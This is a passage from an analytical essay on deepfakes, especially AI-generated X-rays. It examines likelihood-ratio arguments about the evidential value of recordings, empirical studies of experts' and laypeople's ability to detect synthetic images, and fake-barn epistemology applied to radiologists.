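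This helps an insurer more than a radiologist. If 500 suspicious X-rays come from the same clinic, a statistical test may show that many are synthetic, though perhaps not which ones. The radiologist usually has one image. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the reply assumes known distributions and many independent samples, and someone judging a single item from an unknown source has neither. The frames of a video don't count as independent samples, because they come from the same attempt and share many features.

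### The forger chooses what to send

The limit on detection applies to a generator's typical outputs, but a forger doesn't have to submit a typical one. He can make a hundred X-rays, delete the ones with strange bones, and submit the best. A detection rate measured on unselected fakes will then overstate how often submitted fakes are detected.

Suppose an examiner catches 95% of the fakes a model produces. If the outcome of each attempt is independent, a forger who makes 14 fakes has a 51% chance that at least one would get past her. He still has to work out which one. He could do this with a copy of the detection program she uses, or perhaps with the help of an accomplice who has similar training. If he can only judge the fakes himself by eye, selecting among them helps him less, although he can still discard the obvious failures.

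On social media, the audience can select which version of a fake video spreads. According to *Is That Real?*, the State of Maryland's guide to fake wildlife videos, every prompt gives a new video, and AI accounts often post several versions in the hope that one will attract views. Most people then see only the version that succeeded.

Genuine images can mislead as well. A cracked lens distorts a scene, and a shadow on an X-ray can look like a fracture. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) draw the same contrast among animals in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. A vervet monkey that gives the eagle alarm when it sees an aeroplane has made a mistake, while the harmless milk snake evolved a coral snake's stripes because they deceive predators. Both produce false positives, but natural errors are much easier to allow for. A claimant's need for money doesn't make shadows more common on X-rays,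 so a hospital can count last year's errors and expect a similar number this year.

Forgers produce fakes where a false belief will benefit them. Harris notes that fakes pose a greater threat to our knowledge that a politician uttered a slur than to our knowledge that she uttered a platitude, although the two videos would be equally easy to make. P(R|not-S) can therefore be negligible on average and high in the cases that people dispute. If one X-ray in 10,000 is fake across a whole hospital, but one in 20 is fake among those attached to contested injury claims, a radiologist who relies on the first figure will underestimate the rate of fakes among the contested claims by a factor of 500. Forgers also respond to detection. Once an examiner explains in court that the fakes have a tell-tale edge on the bone, later forgers can discard any image that has it.

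### Why realism adds nothing

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply the same reasoning to scientific results produced with generative AI. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that a result looks convincing if it is what its makers say it is, divided by the probability that it looks convincing if it isn't. They argue that the ratio depends almost entirely on the denominator, because genuine results usually look convincing already and the numerator can't exceed 1.

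In the ministers example, filming every guilty minister would raise the numerator from 0.6 to 1, but the ratio only from 2 to 3.3. Reducing the denominator from 0.30 to 0.01 would multiply the ratio by 30. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "denominator collapse" for the opposite change, in which the denominator rises toward the numerator until the ratio falls to 1 and a convincing appearance is no longer evidence of anything.

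The paper's main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a recording of brain activity. Some recent versions use a diffusion model, which produces a photorealistic picture even when the brain signal contributes very little. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. Someone who thought there was a 9.1% chance that the method worked should raise this to only about 9.6% after seeing a realistic picture. Now suppose the test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the image the person saw from among 100 candidates, and that genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time. The ratio is then 90, so the same picture would be very strong evidence if it passed this test.

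*When Looking Is No Longer Enough* explains why people nevertheless find realistic pictures impressive. An observer thinks of a detailed image as one of a huge number that could have appeared, and concludes that it could hardly look right by chance. In the paper's illustration, the observer imagines a million possibilities, but one output in 50 would look convincing even if the target were absent. If genuine results look convincing 90% of the time, a convincing image is 45 times as likely when the target is present as when it is absent, but the observer feels as if it were 900,000 times as likely. The paper calls this difference phantom evidence. It grows if researchers try 20 independent analyses and report the most convincing, because the true ratio then drops to about 2.7.

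A sharper image widens the imagined range of possibilities without making a convincing fake any less likely, so it increases the phantom evidence and leaves the real evidence unchanged. Polishing a picture after the recording also cannot add information about its subject, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

This seems to conflict with what Aczel and colleagues found, since their detectors improved at higher resolution. The difference is in how the judge uses the extra detail, which is evidence only if a fake would probably have got it wrong. Merely noticing that an image is sharp tells her nothing if fakes are equally sharp. Searching the detail for errors can tell her a lot, provided the generator still makes errors there and she knows what they look like.

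Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the denominator directly. They trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who told investigators to check that a property is absent where it should be. For a radiologist, this means counting the fakes she accepts in a test that mixes known fakes with genuine scans.

They concede that their mathematics is ordinary probability theory, that the numerator is not always close to 1, and that their main example comes from their own earlier research. The percentages for realistic pictures are also assumed, not measured. The argument is most convincing where people judge by general impression and a fake can easily satisfy them. If a fake can't easily pass an independent check, the denominator stays low and passing the check is still good evidence.

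### Genuine recordings have multiplied too

Carlson accepts Fallis's formula but thinks it gives the opposite result. During the twentieth century, cameras spread much faster than convincing fakes, so P(R|S) rose while P(R|not-S) stayed low. Since then, fakes have become more common, but so have camera phones and websites for sharing recordings. By May 2019, people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Carlson conjectures that P(R|S) has grown far more than P(R|not-S). If so, recordings carry more information than they did before digital technology.

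This is a fair correction to any argument based only on the number of fakes. Suppose that 30 years ago a convincing clip turned up for 2% of guilty ministers and 1% of innocent ones, and that the figures are now 60% and 30%. The ratio is 2 in both cases. Fakes would have cancelled out the benefit of having more phones, but a clip would be as strong evidence of guilt as it was before.

The YouTube figure is weak support for the conjecture, however, because it counts videos, while P(R|S) is the probability that a particular event leads to a recording. More cooking videos don't make it more likely that somebody films a bribe. P(R|S) also can't rise above 1, while P(R|not-S) can keep growing until it catches up. Carlson's point is most plausible for events that used to go unrecorded, such as an assault in the street, and much less so for medical images. Doctors were already X-raying most suspected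 wrist fractures long before AI could generate X-rays, so genuine images have little room to increase and offset the fakes.

Carlson himself finds the result odd. If the problem were only the proportion of fakes, flooding the internet with genuine videos would solve it, but he doubts that this would help people who can't tell which videos are genuine. He concludes that the danger lies in this inability, and supports this with a separate argument about evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well. The two diagnoses are closer than he suggests, because P(R|not-S) already includes how often viewers accept fakes.

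He also considers how Fallis might eventually be right. Developers train generators on genuine recordings, so more recordings lead to more and better fakes, and P(R|not-S) could begin to grow faster than P(R|S). In 2021 he thought this was not yet happening, and he noted that people could make deepfake videos of celebrities but not of ordinary people, who appeared in too little footage. A lack of earlier images no longer protects everyone. Software can make chest X-rays from written descriptions, so a forger may need no earlier image of the person whose name will be on the file.

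### Would the loss matter?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree with Fallis that fakes reduce the information that photographs and videos carry. They deny that this is a serious threat, because mimics are common in nature and animals go on using signals. Biologists have identified several things that keep signals mostly honest, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga find each of them in photography:

- *Common interest:* Parent birds and their chicks both benefit if chicks beg only when hungry. Similarly, people who share family albums or news pictures usually want them to be accurate, as do the people who look at them.
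- *Physical limits:* A funnel-web spider shows its weight by vibrating the web, and it can't easily vibrate like a heavier spider. A Polaroid is hard to alter for a similar reason, and automatic cameras leave less room for interference.
- *Cost:* A sickly peacock can't afford a magnificent tail. A convincing fake photograph used to take more skill and time than a genuine one.
- *Punishment:* Rhesus monkeys harass others that find food and fail to call. Newspapers and scientific journals take severe measures against people who manipulate images.

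In 2022, there was good reason to think that the difficulty of making a convincing deepfake video offered protection against them. Making one required a powerful graphics processor, skill in editing and dubbing, considerable time, and many high-quality recordings of both the target and someone who looked similar. Much of that protection has since gone, and the State of Maryland guide indicates that a prompt is now enough to make a video. Some synthetic images are even easier to produce than genuine ones. For example, an X-ray of a broken wrist can be generated from a sentence or two, without an injured patient or an X-ray machine.

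The other safeguards are also weak in the cases that reach an expert. A fraudulent claimant and an insurer have no common interest in an accurate picture. A digital file has none of the physical limits of a Polaroid. Punishment is still possible, but it does little to deter anonymous forgers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that a signal may lose its value if faking it becomes as easy as producing it honestly and the other safeguards are weak. They thought this unlikely for photography as a whole, and it may still be, because most people who send photographs to friends have no reason to deceive them. Contested insurance claims fit the description much better.

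Their second argument is that even frequent fakes may do little harm. A bee that can't tell real flowers from pollen-free imitations may do well to visit both, because a wasted trip is a small loss compared with a missed flower. If the imitations were carnivorous plants, even a few could make visiting flowers a bad policy. Similarly, they say it would be sensible to keep trusting videos if most deepfakes showed cats in funny situations, since a false belief about a cat hardly matters.

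Whether to act on a recording depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. At a 17% probability of guilt, the odds are 5 to 1 that the minister is innocent, so a newspaper should accuse him only if exposing a guilty minister does more than five times as much good as accusing an innocent one does harm. At 86%, it should accuse him unless the harm is more than six times the good. Because the consequences matter, losing information is more serious in medicine, law and politics, where a false belief can lead to an unnecessary operation or a wrongful conviction. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that a single deepfake could do great harm, for example by changing votes in an election, but their argument concerns the value of photographs and videos in general.

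They also argue that fakes can't destroy the trust they depend on, because a mimic gains nothing once predators ignore the pattern. They expect honest signals and fakes to reach a stable balance in most cases. But that balance could be bad for viewers and may take a long time to reach. The Scientist's *Snake Imitators Persist* describes harmless scarlet king snakes in the Carolina Sandhills, where the coral snakes they resemble disappeared in the 1960s. Christopher Akcali and David Pfennig expected the king snakes to lose the resemblance once it no longer protected them, but the snakes became better mimics over the next 15 to 20 generations.

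## How well do experts tell synthetic items from genuine ones?

In a study that Tordjman (2026) published in the journal *Radiology*, 17 radiologists judged 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. According to RSNA, they worked at 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience. The study had three phases:

1. The researchers concealed the purpose of the study and showed the radiologists 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, 77 of them made with ChatGPT. The radiologists rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis, and the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.
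2. The researchers then revealed that some images were synthetic and asked the radiologists to sort them. Their average accuracy was 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.
3. The radiologists sorted another 110 X-rays, all of chests. Half came from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers developed to make chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 70%.

RSNA reports that scores in the third phase ranged from 62% to 78%. Tordjman's abstract gives the same two figures as the 95% confidence interval for the average, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

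The 41% is the share of radiologists, seven of the 17, who noticed any fakes. It doesn't measure how many fakes each of the seven noticed. The other ten looked through 77 fakes without reporting one. People often misreport the figure. For example, *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article on deepfakes for clinicians, states that the radiologists identified only 41% of the synthetic images without prompting.

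The first phase is closest to ordinary work, because hospitals don't warn radiologists to expect fakes. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. Even so, the researchers' question was a hint that something might be wrong, and half the images were fake. A radiologist who came across a single fake in a normal week would have much less reason to suspect it.

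### Right about the fracture, wrong about the file

According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images, although ten of the 17 had reported no fakes.

Four pathologists showed the same pattern even more clearly in *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*. They looked at 80 images of small patches of kidney tumour tissue, half of them synthetic, and judged whether each was real and whether the tumour was low-grade or high-grade. They did no better than chance at telling real images from synthetic ones, but their grading was 92% accurate on average for both. Accuracy was measured against grades from the researchers' own software, though using individual pathologists' grades instead gave similar results. Because the patches were small, the pathologists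 had little surrounding detail in which to notice a mistake.

We should expect these results if a generator reproduces the features that experts use for diagnosis. An easy, confident diagnosis is therefore no sign that an image is genuine. A second opinion doesn't help either if the second radiologist only checks the diagnosis, because she will probably see the same fracture.

### What newer generators changed

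In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two newer image models by having four radiologists each judge 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. The radiologists caught only 45% of the fakes but accepted 92.4% of the real images. They caught 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, and 34% of those made by adding disease to a real person's normal X-ray. When the better of the two models added the disease, they caught 30%.

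Much of the difference between radiologists' results in Tordjman's study and this one could come from how willing they were to call an image fake, rather than from a large drop in ability. A reader reluctant to call images fake will miss more fakes and reject fewer real images. The average of 45% and 92.4% is about 69%, close to the 70% and 75% in Tordjman's study, where half the images were fake. The two studies also used different readers and images, so we can't tell how much harder the newer fakes were.

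This reluctance made a verdict of "fake" stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". Wang's radiologists were about six times as likely to call a fake image fake as to call a real one fake, so their suspicion was fairly good evidence. They were only 1.7 times as likely to call a real image real as to call a fake one real, so an insurer would learn very little from being told that a scan is real. For the hardest group of fakes, this second ratio was 1.3.

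The four readers also differed greatly. Of the 320 fakes in the hardest group, the three radiologists with 13 to 20 years of experience each caught between 95 and 146, while the fourth, with four years of experience, caught 15. For fakes made from real X-rays, the researchers later showed each reader the ones he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was synthetic. Because the reader had to choose one, reluctance to call an image fake couldn't affect the result. On the hardest fakes, the radiologist with 20 years of experience chose correctly 98% of the time and the least experienced one 61%. This suggests a real difference in skill, but one junior radiologist isn't enough to show that experience caused it.

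Overall, the readers identified 79% of the missed fakes from one model and 84% of those from the other in these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The fakes therefore differed visibly from real X-rays, but the readers had overlooked the differences when they saw one image at a time. A radiologist at work usually has no matching genuine image to compare with a suspicious one.

Experts can barely tell some synthetic scans from real ones. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction from standard MR images* describes software that turns one kind of MRI scan into another. Two experienced neuroradiologists called about 19% of the synthetic scans fake, but they also called about 17% of the real ones fake. Like the fakes that were hardest to detect in Wang's study, the synthetic scans were made from images of real people, so the software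 didn't have to generate the anatomy from scratch.

Newer fakes are not always harder to detect. Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, tested 15 radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons on 30 real and 30 synthetic knee X-rays. Average accuracy was 61%, lower than in Tordjman's study three years later. The 2022 images were only 210 pixels on each side, and small images can hide errors in fine detail. One fake deceived 86% of the experts and another deceived none, so a study's result depends heavily on which fakes it includes.

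### Do experts do better than other people?

None of these studies showed the same images to people without medical training, so they don't measure the expert advantage directly. Laypeople's results in other tests allow only a rough comparison.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, built an image set called SLED-1400. It has 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The other 1,200 images are synthetic versions from six generators. Each of 136 laypeople judged ten real and ten synthetic images. Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. They judged about 35% of the synthetic images to be real and about 36% of the real photographs to be synthetic, including just over half of the real receipts.

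The participants' success depended mainly on the generator. They caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest one, but only 51.0% and 48.5% of those from the two strongest. They still did slightly better than chance at telling the strongest generators' fakes from real photographs, since they rejected only 36% of the real ones, but not nearly well enough for anyone to rely on them. Tan and colleagues describe the 51.0% and 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance because tossing a coin would catch half of the fakes, but it would also reject half of the real photographs.

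Other groups of laypeople have done both better and worse. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 165 people averaged 54% on images that Pavão had selected for their difficulty. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people on deepfake videos, mostly face swaps. One group averaged 74% on professionally filmed material, and the other 78% on home recordings. Laypeople's averages therefore range from 54% to 78% depending on the test, and the radiologists' averages of 70% and 75% fall within this range. Showing an expert advantage requires testing both groups on the same items.

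A study of intelligence analysts comes closer to doing so. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government and handled synthetic media as part of their jobs. Before training, the analysts were right 72% of the time. Members of the public had averaged about 75% on the larger collection from which the researchers chose the images. The image sets weren't identical, but the analysts showed no sign of an advantage.

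### What kind of experience helps?

Experience in general doesn't seem to make people better at spotting fakes. Tordjman found no correlation between the length of radiologists' careers and their ability to spot them, and neither did a larger study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, which AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes. They asked 182 radiologists to judge 10 real images and 20 synthetic ones, including X-rays, ultrasound images, and CT and MRI scans. The radiologists caught 75% of the fakes and accepted 83% of the real images.

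Familiarity with AI didn't help in either study. This is not very surprising, since someone can use a chatbot every day without ever judging whether an X-ray is synthetic or learning whether they were right.

Specialised knowledge helped somewhat. In Tordjman's study, radiologists who specialise in bones and joints were significantly more accurate than the others. In Cronshaw and Williams's larger study, radiologists whose specialism matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the rest. One possible reason is that specialists know real anatomy in more detail. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that the most common clue in Tordjman's study was overly smooth bone with an outer layer of uniform thickness, which a bone specialist is well placed to notice. Radiologists noted it in 47% of cases. But the advantage in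 the larger study was small, and it will shrink if later generators make more realistic bones.

In a small study of dermatologists, the more experienced doctors were worse at spotting a fake image. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of faces with vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. One picture came from ChatGPT and the others were real. Eight of the nine trainees recognised the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists did. The three leading specialists in vitiligo all thought it was real.

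Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the experts quickly recognised vitiligo and didn't ask whether the picture was genuine. This could explain why they accepted the fake, but not why they rejected so many real photographs. The accuracy figures imply that the experienced dermatologists called the real photographs fake about 61% of the time, and the synthetic picture fake only 36% of the time. The trainees were also unreliable, rejecting 12 of the 27 real photographs they judged. The test included only one fake, which may just have happened to look convincing to older doctors.

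The study's other result may be more useful. After learning which picture was fake, all three leading specialists pointed out that the facial hair growing from the white patches had kept its colour, although vitiligo normally whitens hair too. None of the trainees mentioned this, and most cited odd textures or a general impression. The specialists knew something that could have exposed the fake, but they didn't use it until they were told the answer. Hindsight may have made the flaw seem more obvious than it was. To check this, the researchers could have told some participants that a real photograph was fake and counted the "errors" they found in it.

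Expertise in faces doesn't seem to be enough either. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier research in which experience with forensics or face recognition gave people no reliable advantage on the best synthetic images. This is a little surprising, since forensic work involves looking for manipulation. Among their own analysts, those with no forensic experience scored 63% before training, while those with some scored about 74%. Analysts with more than a year of experience did no better than those with less. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference may be due to chance, and even the experienced analysts only matched the public.

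### Does training help, and does it last?

The analysts then took a 30-minute class. An instructor showed them 50 synthetic images and seven real ones, and pointed out signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, impossible objects and inconsistent shadows. Each analyst judged one set of 40 images before the class and a different set of 40 after it. Half the group started with set A and the other half with set B.

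Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and that most of the improvement was on real photographs. Their own figures point to a smaller and different effect. The number they use comes from a term in their statistical model that, in this design, compares all the answers about set A with all the answers about set B. It therefore shows which set was easier. To measure the effect of the class, we should compare people who saw the same images before and after it:

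| Images | Accuracy before the class | Accuracy after the class |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

The gain is between 5 and 6 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on synthetic images and 3 on real ones, the reverse of what the paper reports. The class probably helped. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages over the two orders, found that the analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart. But the paper's claim that training mainly makes people fairer to real photographs is not well supported.

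This matters because other kinds of training have made people more suspicious of real faces as well as synthetic ones. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on synthetic faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Overall accuracy still rose, at least when half of the images were fake. Gray and colleagues trained super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, who also caught more fakes but mistook more real faces for fakes.

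How people learn also seems to matter. In a study by Bray and colleagues, a written checklist of signs without examples or feedback didn't significantly improve performance. People also don't get better just by judging more images. SLED-1400 participants were right 63% of the time on their first five images and 64% on their last five, and Pavão found little improvement among people who took his test repeatedly. Thinking for longer didn't help the SLED-1400 participants either. Their fastest answers were right 72% of the time and their slowest 61%, probably because they spent longest on the images they found hardest.

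The analysts took their second test immediately after the class, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted. When Facebook published tips on spotting false news, a related kind of training, Americans became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the effect didn't persist.

A change of generator is probably a bigger threat to what people learn. The class and the test both used images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the fakes from CycleGAN, an older kind of generator, but took more than three-quarters of a diffusion model's images for real pictures or altered versions of real ones. Their experience made little difference. A doctor who had learned to spot the older fakes could easily have thought she was good at spotting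 fakes in general. Training would need regular updates with images from current generators, and forgers may use a generator before anyone has made training material from it.

### Asking more people

Several people together may judge more accurately than one person alone. In the experiment by Postiglione and colleagues, an average of about six people judged each video. The researchers combined their answers, giving more weight to people who had been accurate on other videos. Accuracy rose from 74% to 89% for the professionally filmed videos and from 78% to 93% for the home recordings.

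Combining experts' answers helps when they make different mistakes. Goldman's warning about experts who agree applies to the two neuroradiologists, who agreed closely about which MRI scans were synthetic although neither did better than chance. It also applies to the three leading vitiligo specialists, who were unanimous and wrong. In both cases, a second opinion would have made a client more confident but no more accurate.

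Wang's radiologists agreed much less, so they were probably missing different fakes. But a majority vote would still not have helped them with the hardest ones. If three readers each catch 30% of the fakes and their mistakes are independent, at least two will catch a given fake only about 22% of the time. If a hospital instead investigated every image that even one reader suspected, the three would catch about 66% of the fakes but also raise more false alarms about real images.

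### One fake in a thousand

Most of these tests contain a far higher proportion of fakes than a hospital archive does, and that proportion affects how likely a flagged image is to be fake. Suppose a radiologist catches 75% of fakes and accepts 75% of real images, and that one image in 1,000 is fake. Out of 100,000 images, she flags 75 of the 100 fakes and 24,975 of the 99,900 real images. Only 75 of the 25,050 images she flags, or about 0.3%, are fake.

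Now suppose that half the images are fake, as might happen in a batch from a clinic under investigation for fraud. Out of 1,000 images, she passes 375 real ones and 125 fakes. A quarter of the images she passes are fake, although she is as skilled as before.

The table gives results for this radiologist and for one who matches the average reader in Wang's study, catching 45% of fakes and accepting 92.4% of real images. It also includes a rate of one in 20, which might be realistic for contested insurance claims.

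| Share of images that are fake | Reader | Fakes among the images flagged | Fakes among the images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% on both | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wang's average | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 20 | 75% on both | 14% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 20 | Wang's average | 24% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 75% on both | 75% | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | Wang's average | 86% | 37% |

When fakes are rare, neither radiologist would be much use as a routine check on every scan. Nearly every image that either one passes is genuine, but mostly because nearly every image was genuine to begin with. Passing an image reduces the chance that it is fake from 0.1% to 0.03% at best. To find 75 fakes, the hospital would have to investigate about 25,000 images, and most patients whose scans came under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. The more cautious radiologist would flag about 7,600 images and catch 45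 fakes.

Insurers and courts are most likely to ask for an expert's opinion when fakes are common. In that situation, a flag is quite good evidence of forgery, but a pass gives little reassurance. The cautious reader does worse here on the measure that matters to an insurer, because more than a third of the images she passes are fake.

These calculations assume that a reader performs equally well however common fakes are, which is unlikely. Fakes made up 80% of the images in Wang's study, and readers who expect fakes look for them. A radiologist in a hospital where nearly every scan is genuine has little reason to look, so she would probably raise fewer false alarms than the table implies and also miss more fakes. Ten of Tordjman's 17 radiologists reported no fakes, even though half the images were synthetic.

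## Does an expert who is right about a genuine item still know it?

Suppose one of the radiologists who noticed no fakes in Tordjman's study correctly said that a genuine X-ray showed a broken bone. She was right because of her training, but the next image might have been a fake, and she would have believed that one too. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position knows that the bone is broken.

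### Henry and the barns

The best-known example of this kind of luck comes from *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976). A man called Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and most people would say he knows that it is a barn. Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has only just arrived and hasn't passed any of them, and the object he pointed out is a real barn. Goldman expected most of us to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

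Henry's justification can't explain the change, because he has the same evidence whether or not there are façades nearby. The case also differs from Gettier's, because the barn itself causes Henry's belief, through ordinary eyesight, whereas Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing the belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

Goldman's solution was that a person knows that something is true only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which it is false. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a façade, but the façades in the district make that possibility relevant, and he can't rule it out from the road.

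On this account, skill can give one person knowledge that another lacks. In another of Goldman's examples, Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. Sam knows that this is Judy if he regularly tells the twins apart, even if he has no idea how, but not if he would have taken Trudy for Judy. Similarly, a radiologist who would have recognised a fake can know that a genuine scan shows a fracture in her patient's wrist, while an equally good diagnostician who would have accepted the fake does not. The test results suggest that few radiologists could recognise the best fakes reliably enough.

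### Derek's batch of scans

Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, adapts the example to a hospital. In his SCAN case, a radiologist named Derek has to check a batch of scans for lung tumours. A hacker has added synthetic tumours to all but one of them. Derek happens to open the unaltered scan, studies it carefully and correctly concludes that it is free of tumours.

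Matthews applies Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge to the case. The theory has two conditions, and the first is that a person's true belief must be due in good part to his own cognitive ability. Derek meets this condition. He doesn't lack ability just because somebody has tampered with his files, any more than a footballer who reliably scores penalties lacks it because she would miss in a monsoon.

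The second condition is safety, which requires that a belief formed on the same basis could not easily have been false. Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of close possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone that differ little from what happened. In Pritchard's current version, only close worlds in which the person believes something false count against safety. In an earlier version, close worlds in which the person doesn't form the belief also counted. Pritchard changed it because of cases like a student who remembers that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 but whose confidence varies. She might have given no answer on another day, but she still knows the date today. Similarly, a radiologist who might have been too cautious to give a verdict can still know that the verdict she gave is true.

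Matthews's argument that Derek lacks knowledge has four steps:

1. Derek bases his belief on how the scan looks to a trained reader.
2. He could easily have opened a different scan from the batch.
3. He could not have told the added tumours from real ones, so on the same basis he would have believed something false.
4. His belief is therefore unsafe, and he doesn't know that the scan is free of tumours.

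The third step is less secure than it looks. If Derek had opened another scan, he would have falsely believed that the patient had a tumour, whereas he actually believes that his patient has none. Since the hacker only added tumours, a scan from this batch that shows no tumour is very good evidence that the patient has none. Henry's position is different because a façade would have led him to the same kind of belief he actually holds, that he is looking at a barn. Matthews sometimes defines safety so that any false belief formed on the same basis counts against a belief's safety, and on that definition the argument works. The example can also easily be repaired without that definition. Suppose the hacker removed tumours from the other scans, as the CT-GAN software can do, or that the untouched scan is the only one that shows a real tumour. Then the altered scans would have misled Derek into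 the same conclusion he reached correctly, and his position would match Henry's.

### One fake is enough

Matthews then changes the example so that only one scan in the batch is altered. Pritchard measures risk by how little would have to change for things to go wrong, not by probability, and by that measure Derek still doesn't know. He was unlikely to open the altered scan, but he could easily have done so. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently for her to win. Many philosophers think this is why she doesn't know that her ticket has lost until she hears the result.

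Matthews argues that people who watch videos online are in much the same position. Convincing fakes may be rare, but a viewer could easily come across one, so even her true beliefs are unsafe. He calls the result local scepticism, because it denies knowledge from online video but not from perception in general. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) distinguishes this loss of knowledge from the more familiar worry that fakes will give us more false beliefs. A viewer who never believes a fake might still lose her knowledge of what the genuine videos show.

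The same argument applies to voices. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong reportedly transferred $35 million because a caller used the cloned voice of a company director he had spoken to before. If such calls could easily happen, a manager who takes a genuine call from the director may not know who is speaking.

Matthews presents this scepticism as a problem for Pritchard, since people depend on videos for much of what they take themselves to know. But it is hard to accept Matthews's claim that a single façade would probably leave Henry's knowledge intact, while a single fake would destroy Derek's. He argues this because a batch with one fake resembles our world more closely than a batch full of fakes does. Safety, however, concerns what could easily have happened to Derek in his own situation, however closely that situation resembles ours. Henry could have looked at the one façade as easily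 as Derek could have opened the one fake.

A better question is how easily this particular person could have encountered the fake. Derek will probably read the whole batch, but a viewer who watches only a national broadcaster's site may never see a deepfake. Matthews considers the reply that people are sensitive to sources and answers that genuine videos and deepfakes are getting harder to tell apart. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because a viewer can tell the broadcaster's site from an anonymous account even if their videos look equally real. Pritchard distinguishes evidence that lets a person discriminate between two possibilities from evidence that merely favours one of them.

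Matthews suggests two ways to avoid the scepticism. One is John Greco's theory, on which a person has an ability only relative to an environment, and beliefs formed through it need only be true "almost always" in that environment. On this theory, Derek knows when the batch contains one fake, because his skill at reading scans counts as an ability there, but not when the batch is full of fakes. This fits the common thought that a very small risk of error shouldn't matter. But the belief that a lottery ticket has lost is also almost always true, so Greco needs another reason to deny that the ticket-holder knows it has lost. He could say that she exercises no ability in forming that belief.

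The other suggestion is Matthews's own idea of a well-trained "digital sensibility", which Álvarez also recommends. Matthews models it on Miranda Fricker's account of how a good listener perceives whether a speaker is sincere and competent. A person learns to see which online content deserves trust through experience, persistent fact-checking and some humility about their own judgement. This could help viewers choose their sources, but it would not help Derek. His file comes from his own hospital's archive, which he has every reason to trust, and he can see nothing wrong with the file.

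### Do most people think Henry knows?

The discussion assumes that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, tested this assumption on 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. In their story, a father named Gerald drives through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings. To keep tourists coming, the townspeople have put up façades that look like houses. Gerald points out a cow and then a real house. Some participants rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The analysis included only the 169 people who had agreed both that Gerald saw the cow or house they were asked about and that he thought he saw it.

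| What Gerald saw | He had passed no façades yet | He had passed many façades |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| A real house | 4.11 | 4.51 |

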